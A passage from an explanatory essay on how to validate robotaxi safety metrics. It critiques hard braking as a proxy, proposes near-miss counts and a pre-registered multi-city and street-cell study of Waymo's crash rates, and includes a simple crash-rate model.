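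Hard braking has a different weakness, which is that it may not mean the same thing for a robotaxi as for a human driver. A person who often brakes hard may be noticing hazards late, but a robotaxi may brake hard because it detected a cyclist whom a person would have overlooked, or because it detected an object that isn't there. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it doesn't brake, so the most dangerous error doesn't appear in the braking record. A link between hard braking and crashes among human drivers would therefore not be enough to justify using hard braking to measure robotaxi safety.

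Near misses are a more relevant measure. A company could count the moments when its car and a pedestrian would have collided within a second or two if neither had changed course. It could also count the cases in which only the other person's reaction prevented a collision. The company would also have to check its recordings to include pedestrians the car failed to detect at the time.

To validate the count, the company would then have to show that the same system has more crashes per mile in places where it has more near misses, after accounting for traffic. Showing that near misses and crashes both fall as the software improves wouldn't be enough, just as a correlation across models doesn't establish one across cities.

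### A study that could work

A convincing study would fix its predictions before the crashes happen and would include cities where the launch went badly or never took place. It could proceed as follows:

1. Before any local training, the company tests its current software on recordings from the new city and from its established cities. Besides the usual metrics, it reports how often the system persistently misses a road user in its path, and how often all its sensors miss the same one.
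2. It repeats the tests just before launch and records how much preparation took place in between.
3. It gives both sets of scores to an outside body before the first driverless mile, so that nobody can pick the most flattering metric later.
4. During supervised driving, it counts near misses and the takeovers that, according to simulation, prevented a crash. It does this in every city it tests, including those where it delays or cancels the launch.
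5. After launch, it reports miles, contacts and crashes every month for each software version. Reviewers who don't know the offline scores judge which crashes the car contributed to.

The first set of scores would test whether a zero-shot drop predicts how much preparation a city needs. The second would test whether any remaining drop predicts crashes after launch. Researchers could estimate the second relation with

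expected crashes = miles × exp(v + g × ln(human crash rate) + b × drop)

Here v depends on the software version, g describes how strongly Waymo's crashes follow those of human drivers, and b is the link between the accuracy drop and the crash rate. If b were 0.07 per point of PDMS, a ten-point drop would roughly double the crash rate, since e^0.7 is about 2. If b were zero, knowing the drop would not help predict Waymo's crash rate once the human crash rate was known.

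There would still be too few cities to compare, but researchers could compare streets instead. Poh and colleagues found that much of the apparent effect of a new city may come from unfamiliar streets, and Waymo's service areas keep growing into new streets. Waymo publishes its miles and crash counts for human drivers in cells of about half a square mile, along with the location of each of its own crashes. Researchers lack only an offline score for each cell, which Waymo could calculate from its recordings.

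If Waymo split its driving in half by mileage, with one half in cells where its models are less accurate than usual, its existing 183 injury crashes would be enough to detect an injury crash rate about 45% higher in that half. If it counted only the crashes to which its car contributed, perhaps 29 of the 183, the rate would have to be about two and a half times as high. These are large differences, but Waymo could look for them without any more driving.

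The analysis would have to separate the effects of inaccurate models from those of difficult streets. A crowded district could have both more detection errors and more crashes, even if the errors caused none of the crashes. The human crash counts would account for part of this. A stronger test would follow the same cells through successive software releases, because the streets would change little between them. If crashes and near misses fell most in the cells where offline accuracy improved most, that would be much better evidence of a link than any ranking of five cities.
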